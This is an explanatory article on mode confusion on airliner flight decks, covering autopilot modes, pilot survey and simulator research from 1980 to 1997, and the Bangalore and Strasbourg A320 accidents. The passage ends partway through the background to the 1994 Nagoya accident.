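# Mode confusion and automation surprises on airliner flight decks

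## How an airliner's automatic flight modes work

Mode confusion is a pilot's false belief about which mode of an automatic flight system is active, or about what that mode does. A mode is a setting that determines which quantity the system controls, the target for that quantity, and how the system responds to input. Since the 1980s, airline pilots have flown mostly by choosing modes. They select a target, such as an altitude or a speed, and computers move the control surfaces and set the engine thrust to reach it. The computers follow written rules and seldom malfunction, but trained crews have still misjudged what the equipment was doing or would do next, sometimes fatally. Psychologists, computer scientists, accident investigators and regulators have spent about four decades trying to explain why.

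### The equipment and its controls

The autopilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder, the hinged surfaces that pitch, roll and yaw the aircraft. The flight director computes similar steering commands but only displays them, usually as a pair of bars on the main flight display, for a pilot flying by hand. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust. The flight management system (FMS) is a computer that stores the planned route, calculates speeds and heights along it, and can send a series of targets to the autopilot and autothrottle.

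Sherry and Donnelly (2019), in *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes*, describe cockpit automation as layers added over the years. In their account, targets can come from the flight management system or the mode control panel, and commands to the control surfaces and engines can come from the autopilot and autothrottle or from the pilot's stick and thrust levers.

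The mode control panel (Airbus calls it the flight control unit) sits just below the windscreen, within reach of both pilots. It has knobs for setting speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, and buttons for engaging modes. The flight management system (FMS) has a keyboard and small screen for each pilot, called the control display unit, on which the crew types the route and any height or speed restrictions. Sarter and Woods (1993) explain in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that the FMS suits phases such as cruise, where plans rarely change, while the panel suits quick interventions near an airport. For the aircraft to fly the route typed into the FMS, the pilot must also press the panel buttons for vertical navigation (VNAV), in which the FMS manages climb, descent and speed, and lateral navigation (LNAV), in which it steers along the route. When either mode is off,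 the corresponding targets come from the knobs.

VNAV, LNAV, the autopilot and the autothrottle can each be on or off, which makes 16 combinations. Sherry and Donnelly point out that no single display shows which combination is in force. Pilots work this out from the panel lights and the mode annunciator, a row of short labels at the top of the main flight display showing the modes that control thrust, roll and pitch.

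Pitch and thrust both affect speed, so the autopilot and autothrottle have to divide the work. In a climb at a fixed vertical speed, the autopilot uses the elevators to hold the rate of climb and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the airspeed. In some descent modes, the engines instead go to idle and the autopilot uses the elevators to hold the airspeed, so the aircraft descends at whatever rate that speed requires. A pilot who is wrong about the mode may therefore also be wrong about what, if anything, is keeping the aircraft from slowing down.

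### Modes and mode changes

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) loosely defines a mode as a configuration that corresponds to one behaviour or a set of behaviours. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe argue in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* that pilots must understand what each mode controls (such as pitch or thrust), what data about the aircraft it uses, which targets it is meant to achieve, and what happens when the aircraft reaches those targets or fails to.

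Flight modes follow one another, often in a sequence planned in advance. An active mode is controlling the aircraft now, while an armed mode will take over only if a certain condition is met. In Aviation Today in 2005, Victor Riley, a human-factors consultant, described a possible case of an armed mode that never took over. In 1983 Soviet fighters shot down a Korean Airlines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The crew had been flying a fixed heading out of Alaska and should have changed to a mode that follows the planned track across the Pacific. They may not have selected that mode, or they may have selected it correctly and assumed it would engage as usual, when the aircraft never came within the required 7.5 nautical miles (14 km) of the track.

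Sarter and Woods distinguish three causes of a mode change. A pilot can command it, typically by pressing a button. The aircraft can reach a target, such as the selected altitude, where it changes from climbing to level flight. Or the aircraft can reach a protection limit. For example, if a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects a climb or descent so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the aircraft switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode, which gives priority to airspeed. The rate of climb or descent can then change sharply without any action by the crew.

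An indirect mode change is one that the pilot did not directly command. It can happen when the aircraft reaches a target or a limit, or when the pilot alters some other setting, such as the dialled altitude. The FAA uses a narrower term, mode reversion, for an automatic return to an earlier or default mode, and warns in its definition that the crew may not expect it.

The terms for mode problems are easily confused. A mode error occurs when the pilot does something that suits one mode while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods describe a flight deck where one display serves for both vertical speed and flight path angle, so an entry meant as 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as one meant as 2,500 feet per minute. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about the mode, and it can persist for a long time before an action or mode change exposes it. Mode awareness includes both reading the mode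 label correctly and being able to predict the behaviour and mode changes that will follow. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, whether or not anything has failed. Pilots were reporting such events in surveys by the late 1980s.

### A climb from 5,000 to 9,000 feet

Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* works through a climb on the autopilot of a modern airliner of an unnamed type, and the table follows that climb. The display in their example spells out "Capture". The abbreviations below, and the change to altitude hold 50 feet short of the target, come from a guide by the avionics maker Garmin for pilots of other aircraft (*Vertical Modes*, *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* and *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)*, 2026). For altitude capture, white letters mean armed and green letters mean active.

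| Altitude | Event | Active vertical mode | Armed mode | Target | Annunciator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ft | Pilot dials in 9,000 ft | Altitude hold | None | 5,000 ft | ALT in green |
| 5,000 ft | Pilot engages vertical speed | Vertical speed | Altitude capture | Climb of 2,500 ft per minute | VS, with ALTS in white |
| 7,000 ft | Capture begins automatically | Altitude capture | Altitude hold | 9,000 ft | ALTS in green |
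| 8,950 ft | Hold begins automatically | Altitude hold | None | 9,000 ft | ALT in green |

The aircraft stays at 5,000 feet when the pilot turns the knob, because altitude hold keeps its own reference altitude. It climbs only when the pilot engages a climb mode. The active mode then changes twice without further action by the pilot. Between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, the autopilot flies a parabolic path, gradually reducing the climb rate so that the aircraft levels off at 9,000 feet. When this path must begin depends on the aircraft's climb rate, altitude and acceleration, so the 7,000-foot starting point applies only to this climb, and the pilot cannot know it beforehand.

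Now suppose the aircraft is at 8,500 feet, with capture active, when an air traffic controller tells the crew to go back down. If the pilot dials in 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the pilot uses the same knob to dial in 6,000 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing at the vertical speed it had at that moment, with no altitude at which it will stop. The results differ because capture began at 7,000 feet. The autopilot will capture a new altitude set above that height, but a setting below it cancels the capture without starting another.

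One crew described such an event to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They were passing 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000, with the aircraft already in capture mode, when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too gently for either pilot to notice, and no altitude warning sounded. They were at 28,500 feet when the controller asked for their altitude. An altitude deviation on another aircraft type, the MD-88, later became a test case for formal analysis.

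Other autopilots resolve the conflict differently. On the Airbus A320, according to Sarter and Woods, selecting a lower altitude during capture engages open descent, in which the engines go to idle, pitch controls the speed, and altitude restrictions stored in the FMS no longer apply. A habit that a pilot learns on one aircraft type may therefore be wrong on another. The FAA specifically says that the annunciator should show altitude capture, because pilot actions during those few moments may have different effects.

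Mauro and colleagues asked 89 airline pilots to explain a version of the case in which the pilot dials in an altitude below the aircraft just after capture begins, and the aircraft keeps climbing. Forty-nine percent gave only acceptable explanations, and 42 percent gave no acceptable explanation. Even an acceptable explanation might not help a pilot predict what the autopilot will do in other situations. The researchers' own explanation is that a system in capture does not respond to further inputs. A pilot who believed that would wrongly expect the autopilot in Degani and Heymann's example to keep climbing past 9,000 feet when someone dials in 8,000.

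### Where the logic can be read

This behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state, pilot action and measured values always produce the same result. According to Degani and Heymann, more than 80 percent of the code in modern automatic flight control systems consists of logical statements. A typical example is "if the pilot presses this button while the system is in this mode, and this condition is true, then change to that mode." The result can still differ from one flight to the next, because the measured values include the aircraft's climb rate and acceleration at that second. To predict the result, the pilot needs to know both the rule and the values that go into it.

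The rules for changing modes are in the manufacturer's specification. Riley, in Aviation Today, cites a study by researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado, who found 289 rules for transitions between vertical modes on one type, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. A list that long can be complete without making clear how the rules work in combination. Degani and Heymann accept that the designers of the autopilot they studied, and the officials who certified it, did their best, but the design still contained the trap in altitude capture. They relied on extensive simulator time to build and check their own model of the autopilot. A specification also contains no information about the flight in progress. For example, it can give the condition for cancelling a capture, but not the altitude at which the current capture began. It is also an engineering document that pilots do not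 have in front of them.

Pilots have a manual and accompanying training material, which contain only some of the rules. The training material for the MD-11 covered fewer than half of the 289. Degani and Heymann found that the capture condition for the autopilot in the climb example was missing from the manual, ground school and the supervised flying that follows. FAA guidance asks that operators receive "appropriate descriptions" of the modes and their behaviours, which leaves much open to interpretation. Some selection is sensible, since nobody can apply 289 rules from memory in the seconds before a level-off, and Mauro and colleagues agree that pilots do not need the engineering details. But readers cannot tell what has been left out. A manual that describes altitude capture correctly for ordinary use does not mention that turning a knob at the wrong moment will cancel it.

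The mode annunciator is the only one of these sources that changes as the aircraft flies. US regulations require the flight deck to indicate the current mode and any armed modes, transitions and reversions, and a switch's position does not count as an indication. The FAA's guidance says the display should also show the targets, and suggests boxing or flashing a newly engaged mode briefly, for example for ten seconds. Under the guidance, manufacturers may leave out sub-modes that make no operational difference.

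The labels do not show why the mode last changed, what will trigger the next change, or what a given input would do now. They also show no history. In the climb example, the altitude at which capture begins rolls past on the altitude scale just as the label changes, and a pilot who was looking elsewhere cannot recover it. Even a manual that stated the capture rule in full would therefore leave the pilot without the number needed to apply it.

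Some labels make it hard to tell even what the automation is currently doing. The MD-11 researchers found similar-looking annunciations for very different flight paths, and Sherry and Donnelly note that the main flight display does not explicitly show whether the automation is controlling toward the displayed targets. The FAA acknowledges, based on experience in service, that annunciation alone may not make a crew aware of a mode change, especially when workload is high.

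## Pilot surveys and simulator studies, 1980 to 1997

Designers and airlines expected automation to make flying less dependent on fallible people. The trade publication FlightGlobal lists the aims as a lower workload for pilots, more accurate flight, and wide-bodied airliners that could fly without a flight engineer, the third crew member who looked after the engines and other systems. Airlines also stood to save money. At 1980 fuel prices, a large US airline that cut its fuel use by 3 percent could have raised its profits by 23 percent. Human error was a factor in more than half of aircraft accidents, so giving machines more of the work looked like a way to save lives.

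In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) accepted the benefits of automation but doubted that designers could "automate human error out of the system." Earl Wiener taught at the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew flying too close to terrain, with a dramatic drop in terrain accidents after Congress required it in 1974. But they thought automation could also move human error elsewhere, or provoke it. For example, a crew in the southern hemisphere typed a northern latitude into the navigation computer before a flight. Neither the crew nor the computer caught the mistake before takeoff, and the aircraft had to return because the computer could not be reset in the air.

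In a worse case, a safety device malfunctioned on a twin-engine Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles. When an engine loses power on takeoff, the device turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the airflow, so that a hurried pilot won't shut down the wrong engine. A broken hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the device on the right engine, which had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

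Wiener and Curry's first guideline for automatic control was that the system's operation should be easy for the operator to interpret. They also asked whether a system that changes its own configuration should tell the operator afterwards or get the operator's agreement first, and whether it should give a reason. The autopilots described above mostly act first, then show a new label without a reason. NASA and the industry held a workshop on such questions. According to Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener, in *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*, the participants were to consider whether machines should always take over what pilots had done by hand.

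In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some of her examples from aviation. She began with the designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them. Such a designer also makes errors, and still leaves people with the tasks that proved too hard to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. But people who seldom control the process lose the skill to do so. Their knowledge also fades without use, and classroom lessons alone cannot build it properly, because it develops through practice and seeing the results.

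Monitoring a computer is also difficult. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person can and with more information, so the person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable, yet the computer was usually installed because human judgement had not been good enough. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task." She concluded that where people must monitor the details, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if others would be more efficient. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to her paper, adds that training, procedures, design and automation all treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of these remedies would work without it.

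These early papers dealt largely with equipment failures and the people who have to step in. When researchers began asking airline pilots about the new flight decks, many described equipment that had surprised them even though it worked as designed.

### What pilots reported

Wiener surveyed volunteer Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987 and published the results in 1989. According to Sarter and Woods, about 55 percent of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that they still did not understand some modes and features of the FMS. At least a third of these pilots therefore agreed with the first statement but not the second. Wiener said the questions he heard most often on automated flight decks were what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

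Ratings like these show that surprises were common but don't describe them. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, put the same two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and also asked them to describe actual incidents. They sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied had flown the type for an average of 944 hours. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Of the 104 pilots with no previous experience of flight decks with electronic displays and an FMS, 72 percent were still surprised by the automation, compared with 42 percent of the 19 who had such experience.

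The incidents they described, published in 1992, fell into these groups:

| Kind of problem | Reports | What pilots described |
|---|---|---|
| How VNAV calculates and flies a path | 38 | Being unable to picture the path, abrupt control actions, or a descent that did not start |
| Switching between VNAV and the panel's descent modes | 11 | Uncertainty whether VNAV would resume the planned path |
| The speed-based form of VNAV descent | 8 | Not knowing its targets, limits or logic |
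| Leaving approach mode | 6 | Being unable to turn the mode off at low altitude |
| Entering data in the FMS | 54 | Rejected entries, mostly because formats differed between software versions |
| Indirect mode changes | 28 | Most often the switch from vertical speed to level change |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 | Not understanding them, though few thought them important |
| Flight director commands | 11 | Commands that seemed wrong or too abrupt |
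| Active targets | 10 | Losing track of which target the aircraft was following |
| Several methods for one task | 10 | The burden of learning them and choosing between them |
| Entries not carried between FMS pages | 9 | A change on one page that left a related page as it was |
| Partial failures | 3 | Not knowing which functions still worked |

Not all of these reports involve mode confusion. The 54 data-entry reports arose largely because the airline was using three software versions at once, and these required different formats for some entries. The error message, "Invalid Entry", did not include the correct format. Pilots often had this problem when they were short of time, and in some cases it contributed to an aircraft leaving its cleared altitude. But the four VNAV-related groups, which include approach mode, accounted for 63 reports, and the indirect mode changes for another 28.

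In nine reports, the aircraft reached the point where VNAV should have begun the descent and stayed level. In one, the crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the FMS. When they reached the displayed descent point, VNAV, the autopilot and the autothrottle were all on, but the aircraft did not descend. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the aircraft was past the point and its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to rejoin the planned path. That set off an alert at air traffic control, and the airspeed rose to the maximum limit. No equipment had failed. VNAV had not started the descent because the FMS still held the original cruise altitude, which had been correct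 when the crew entered it.

A descent could also fail to start because VNAV will not descend below the altitude set on the mode control panel. If a pilot leaves the cruising altitude there, the aircraft flies past the programmed descent point without descending. Some pilots had not realised that the altitude on the panel would override the one in the computer. Others had reduced their cruise speed on one FMS page and assumed that the descent page would update to match. If the old descent speed was higher than the new cruise speed, the aircraft accelerated just when they expected it to slow down.

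The survey cannot show how often these problems happened. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a problem to report may have been the most likely to reply. The table counts reports, not events per flight, and Sarter and Woods left out problems that only one pilot mentioned. They therefore also watched ten crews train for the 737-300, in 15 simulator sessions. The pilots soon learned the basic operations. In the later sessions, their errors and questions involved much the same problems as the survey reports, including indirect mode changes, VNAV and how to get out of a mode. One pilot could describe what the autothrottle does during takeoff and climb but had difficulty using that knowledge in an aborted takeoff.

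Six of the crews paired a pilot who had flown a similar flight deck with one who had not. The more experienced partner often had to wait while the other learned the basics, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions to avoid slowing things down.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then built a simulated flight around the problems they had collected and published the results in 1994. Twenty airline pilots took part. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, with an average of about 1,000 hours on flight decks of this kind, and six were about to finish their training on it. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a stationary training simulator. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them and recorded what the pilot did and said. Some tests were events in the flight, and others were questions asked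 in quiet moments, such as what label would appear next or what would happen after a certain failure.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or entering an altitude restriction. More than 14 had trouble with seven other tasks, most of which involved unusual events or predicting what the automation would do.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. On the 737-300, the pilot starts a takeoff by moving the thrust levers partway forward and pressing a button. The autothrottle then pushes the levers to takeoff thrust, and below 64 knots it will push them there again if the pilot pulls them back. To stop at 40 knots, the pilot therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as close the levers. From 64 knots on, the autothrottle leaves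 the levers wherever the pilot sets them.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, select reverse thrust and brake, and did not mention the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised that they had missed a step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. The remaining four said unprompted that they would disconnect the autothrottle, but one of them thought this was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

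During takeoff the annunciator shows N1, an engine-speed setting, while the autothrottle is driving the levers, and THR HOLD once the pilot is free to move them. When asked what labels they expected to see, five pilots named both, 12 named one and three named neither. Only one could list all the labels for the takeoff roll in order. The pilots also had to say when go-around mode, which a crew uses to climb away from an abandoned landing, becomes available. The correct answer is below 2,000 feet, if the autothrottle is armed. Five pilots knew that height, eight knew that there was one but could not remember it, and the rest either had no idea or thought that the mode became available at some other event.

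On approach to San Francisco, the autopilot was following the airport's two landing beams, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for descent. The researchers asked how the pilot would leave approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a turn and a change of altitude to avoid other traffic. Three methods work: pressing the go-around buttons, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retuning a navigation radio. Three pilots knew all of them, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode, and five thought selecting another pitch mode, such as altitude hold, would replace it. In an emergency, a pilot might have to try several methods before finding one that worked. Sarter and Woods later put the number who suggested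 an ineffective method at 14, twice the number in their earlier breakdown.

At about 3,000 feet, the researchers switched off the simulated glideslope signal. The glideslope indicator and the flight director bars vanished from the main flight display, and the aircraft continued down at its existing rate. Some pilots were looking straight at that display and still took several minutes to notice, though nobody timed them. Fifty-four percent could say what the failure would do at that height, but only 15 percent knew that it disconnects the autopilots below 1,500 feet. Those percentages fit a group of 13 better than one of 20, so some of the pilots may not have answered, though Sarter and Woods do not say so.

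Several tasks separated the experienced pilots from those still in training:

| Difficulty | In training (6 pilots) | Experienced (14 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Following a line outward from a radio beacon with LNAV | 6 | 7 |
| Saying what happens if the climb is too steep in vertical speed mode | 6 | 5 |
| Describing how to program an intermediate descent in VNAV | 5 | 0 |
| Entering a new target but not engaging a mode to follow it | 5 | 2 |
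| Engaging approach mode without first lowering the panel altitude | 3 | 5 |

The experienced pilots did much better at programming a descent and at remembering to engage a mode, both of which airline pilots do all the time. But Sarter and Woods found no large difference between the groups on the rejected takeoff, the lost glideslope or leaving approach mode. Pilots rarely meet these situations on ordinary flights, so a thousand hours may teach them little about them. The first task in the table also requires an unusual step. LNAV flies only toward waypoints, so the pilot must create one somewhere along the line.

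The two groups also chose different modes. For the line from the beacon, which had to be followed at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used a simple panel mode, while five of the six trainees programmed the FMS. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, most of the experienced pilots programmed the FMS because they had time, while five of the trainees used the panel. Sarter and Woods conclude that experienced pilots match the mode to the situation, while new ones always choose the highest level of automation. Their results fit the claim about experienced pilots but not the one about new pilots, since the trainees mostly chose the panel for the high descent and all chose it for a low climb with a speed limit.

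The percentages need careful interpretation. All 20 pilots were volunteers, and only six were trainees, so each trainee accounts for 17 percentage points in that group's results. The researchers also filled the flight with events they already knew to be troublesome, so an 80 percent failure rate on one question is not the failure rate on an ordinary flight. Many of the tests resembled an oral examination. Some participants argued afterwards that a pilot who forgets to mention the autothrottle in conversation might still feel the levers pushing forward during a real takeoff and hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would do this in time if they did not expect the levers to move. A question can also make a task easier by drawing attention to something the pilot would otherwise have missed. On an airliner, either pilot may catch the other's mistake, but in this study the second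 seat held an instructor who was part of the experiment.

### What the pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods attributed most of the difficulties to gaps in the pilots' mental models, the beliefs they used to predict what the system would do. Pilots knew what to press in familiar situations but understood less well how the modes affected one another. Many regarded the mode control panel and the FMS keyboard as two separate systems and switched to the panel when things became complicated. The two are actually parts of one system, so an altitude set on the panel can stop a descent programmed through the keyboard.

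Thirteen of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Another three could describe its behavior correctly but had left it connected when they explained how they would stop the aircraft. Psychologists call such knowledge inert because a person can recite it when asked but does not think of it when it matters. Bainbridge had predicted much the same for people who learn about a system in a classroom and seldom have to use what they learned. An examination can therefore overstate what a pilot will be able to do in flight.

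Pilots could also be unaware of gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said after the simulator flight. Sarter and Woods cautiously suggested that pilots as a group might be overconfident, because the simulator exposed more and worse problems than surveys had led them to expect. The evidence is indirect, because they compared one group's survey answers with another group's performance. But such gaps might well last, because a pilot can fly for years with a few well-practised methods and never enter the modes that he or she misunderstands. When the automation does something odd, the displays may not explain it, so the pilot learns only that it happened. If overconfidence is common, surveys that ask pilots what they do not understand will underestimate the gaps.

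The last part of their explanation was weak feedback, as the displays did little to help pilots follow what the automation was doing. The information was usually somewhere on the flight deck, but pilots had to know they needed it, find it on the right display or FMS page, and combine it with information from elsewhere, often during a busy climb or descent. Wiener called such equipment "clumsy automation" because it saves effort when pilots have little to do and adds to their work when they have a lot.

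### Mode errors without an action

Psychologists first studied mode errors in word processors and other simple devices, where nothing goes wrong until the user acts. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that this view of mode error was too narrow for automation that people supervise. An autopilot can also change mode without a direct command, sometimes because of something the other pilot entered earlier. A pilot who fails to notice a change that calls for action can therefore get into trouble by doing nothing. The consequences may take minutes to appear, because the FMS can carry out a long series of instructions on its own.

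They made anticipation part of mode awareness because a pilot cannot watch the annunciator continuously and so needs to know when to look. Pilots' trouble in the simulator with naming the label that would appear next was therefore more serious than a poor memory for abbreviations.

They used the Airbus A320 as an example of how complicated this can become. A pilot can select open descent, the idle-thrust mode described earlier, by dialling in a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. The aircraft also enters the mode if the pilot pulls the speed knob while expedite mode is active, or dials in a lower altitude during capture. Only the first action looks like a request to descend. A pilot who knows only that one may have no reason to check the annunciator after the other two.

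Sarter and Woods had done their earlier studies on the 737-300, so they went on to collect surprises from pilots of the A320, whose automation has more authority and does more without being told. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together what they had learned from the whole series. They concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the pilots' mental models have gaps, and the displays give little feedback about what is happening and what will happen next. Crews usually discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft itself, when it flew past an altitude or failed to start down, and not from the displays. By then they might have little time to correct it. (Later researchers used eye tracking, including on the Boeing 747-400, to find out whether pilots were looking at the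 annunciator in the first place.)

Most such misunderstandings did no harm on ordinary flights, because pilots noticed and recovered. Woods and Sarter warned that these recoveries could hide a design weakness. Airlines and pilots had learned to avoid certain modes, passed on cautionary notes, and made up their own routines for awkward situations, so the safety record reflected their skill as well as the quality of the equipment.

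### Feedback or training

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the problem was poor feedback and interaction, not too much automation. He said that a machine can compensate for a growing problem without giving any sign of it. Woods and Sarter give the example of ice or engine trouble that makes one wing produce less lift than the other. The autopilot keeps increasing its correction, and the crew may not learn of the problem until the autopilot is near its limit. They then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human pilot at the controls would probably have mentioned that keeping the wings level was taking more and more effort.

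Woods and Sarter reported that telling pilots to pay closer attention was generally ineffective, and quoted a pilot who said that changes could always "sneak in unless you stare at it." They distinguished between having data on a display and being able to see what it means without much mental work. They thought a good display would help pilots notice things they were not looking for. The lost glideslope is strong evidence for this, because the only sign of the failure was that some symbols had disappeared, and pilots who were looking at the right place missed it.

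Other results support the case for training. A pilot who was asked, before the aircraft had moved, how to stop at 40 knots needed to know what the autothrottle does below 64 knots, and a better display would not have helped. Sarter and Woods found that courses mainly taught recipes for specific tasks. They wanted pilots to learn how the whole system fits together, then keep practising with it once they were flying the aircraft, especially in rare situations. But managers told the researchers that manufacturers were building systems that needed more training than the airlines had time to give. Some courses covered a set of "basic" modes and left pilots to learn the rest on passenger flights, and airlines disagreed about which modes were basic. Bainbridge had already observed that the more reliable a system is, the less practice its operators get, and the more an employer may have to spend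 on training them.

Training and better displays each partly make up for the other's limits. No course can cover every combination of modes and circumstances, and people forget what they do not use. A display can show what the automation is doing, but a pilot still needs some idea of how it works to judge whether that is right. Better feedback should also help pilots learn by showing them why something surprised them. But people remember information better when they have had to think about it, so Bainbridge speculated that a display that makes everything easy to take in might leave operators knowing less about the underlying process. The studies of the 1990s did not test this. Sarter and Woods also did not compare better displays with better training, so their results cannot show which would have prevented more errors.

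They also proposed reducing the number of modes, which would leave less to teach and display. They gave priority to indirect mode changes, which had caused many of the problems. The flight deck had grown complicated over the years as manufacturers added modes and options to satisfy different customers. One airline might use a mode every day that another never used, and modes that did the same job had different names on different aircraft. Simplifying them would have required competing manufacturers and airlines in several countries to agree on which modes to remove.

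## Accidents from 1990 to 1995 and the first regulatory review

The pilots who answered Sarter and Woods's questionnaires had recovered from their surprises, but in the same years several crews flying new Airbus aircraft did not recover from theirs. Flight recorders store what an aircraft did and what its pilots said, so investigators can reconstruct a mode problem almost second by second. They have to infer what the pilots believed from remarks and control movements, and the evidence often fits more than one belief.

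### Bangalore, 1990

On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 came down short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. On final approach it was in open descent, a mode that keeps the engines at idle. This mode is useful for descending from cruising height. Near the runway, however, the aircraft must follow a shallow path, and the autothrust normally adds power to maintain speed. With the engines at idle, the aircraft slows if the pilot raises the nose to stay on that path.

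The crew seem to have known which mode they were in, because one of them mentioned it shortly before the crash. The autothrust would have returned to holding speed if both flight directors had been off, but one was still on. India's court of inquiry concluded that the pilots failed to push the thrust levers forward in time, although they knew about the mode and had heard the automatic height calls at 400, 300 and 200 feet.

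The court could not establish why open descent had engaged. The most likely explanation was that one pilot meant to set a descent of 700 feet per minute but turned the neighbouring altitude knob to 700 feet. The airport is nearly 3,000 feet above sea level, so that target would have been underground. Selecting a lower altitude during capture puts the A320 into open descent, so turning the wrong knob could have been enough to cut the thrust to idle. If so, the crew later identified the mode correctly but were slow to respond to its effect on their speed.

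### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French domestic airline Air Inter flew into a wooded mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew had planned to follow the landing beams to one end of the runway and then circle to land from the other. When the controller warned of a delay, they changed to an approach based on a radio beacon. The beacon gave them direction and distance but no glideslope, so they had to set the descent themselves. The aircraft began descending at about the right place, 11 nautical miles (20 km) from the beacon.

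The University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives the aircraft's descent rate as 3,300 feet per minute, when about 800 would have been normal. At that rate, the descent from 5,000 feet lasted about 45 seconds. The aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300.

These numbers suggest a mode error. The planned path sloped down at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute at approach speed. On the A320's panel, pilots set flight path angle and vertical speed with the same knob, and a button switched between the two. If the captain dialled in 3.3 while the aircraft was in vertical speed mode, the autopilot would have flown a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. He might have forgotten to change the mode. In *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, Adenot and Nehme suggest another possibility, that he wanted vertical speed mode but dialled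 in the 3.3 he remembered from his approach briefing. Only the first would be mode confusion, since in the second he would have known the mode and entered the wrong kind of number.

Nobody has proved either version. The commission considered both flight paths that the crew had commanded and ones that they had not, and the conclusions reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* do not rule out a failure of the control panel. According to the University of Bielefeld account, the investigation reached no definitive explanation. Some later writers are more certain. In *Autoflight Audit*, Rosenkrans (2008) uses a passage of the accident report taken from a website on automation problems. The passage states that the crew were mistaken about the mode, and Rosenkrans does not mention the alternatives.

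If there was a mode error, the annunciator would have correctly shown vertical speed mode throughout the descent. The Commission of Investigation thought pilots were unlikely to notice such a mix-up from the symbols on the main flight display, and recommended that the display also show the target value. It judged that the design of the controls "could have contributed" to the accident, a suitably cautious conclusion given the evidence.

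### Moscow and the earlier warnings

The Nagoya accident of 1994 involved a conflict between pilot and autopilot that Airbus had known about for years. The conflict arose from the way an airliner controls its pitch. The horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, can tilt as a whole, and the elevator runs along its rear edge. Pilots and autopilots use the elevator for quick corrections. For lasting corrections, they trim the aircraft by slowly tilting the stabiliser until the elevator can return to neutral. On the Airbus A300-600, the stabiliser and elevator together have about three times the area of the elevator alone, so a stabiliser tilted to its limit can overpower the elevator.

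A pilot who pushed on the control column while the autopilot was on could move the elevator, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser. If the pilot pushed to descend while the autopilot was in a mode that called for a climb, the autopilot would tilt the stabiliser to raise the nose and the pilot would have to push harder, until the stabiliser reached its limit. Meanwhile, the two surfaces would largely cancel each other out, so the flight path would give little warning.

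The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a set of lessons from Nagoya, describes several earlier cases. In March 1985, an A300 levelled off at its selected altitude while the crew wanted to keep descending. They pushed the nose down against the autopilot, the stabiliser went to its nose-up limit, and the aircraft pitched up to 24 degrees before they recovered. Airbus responded with a modification, approved in 1988, that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force, except in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing.

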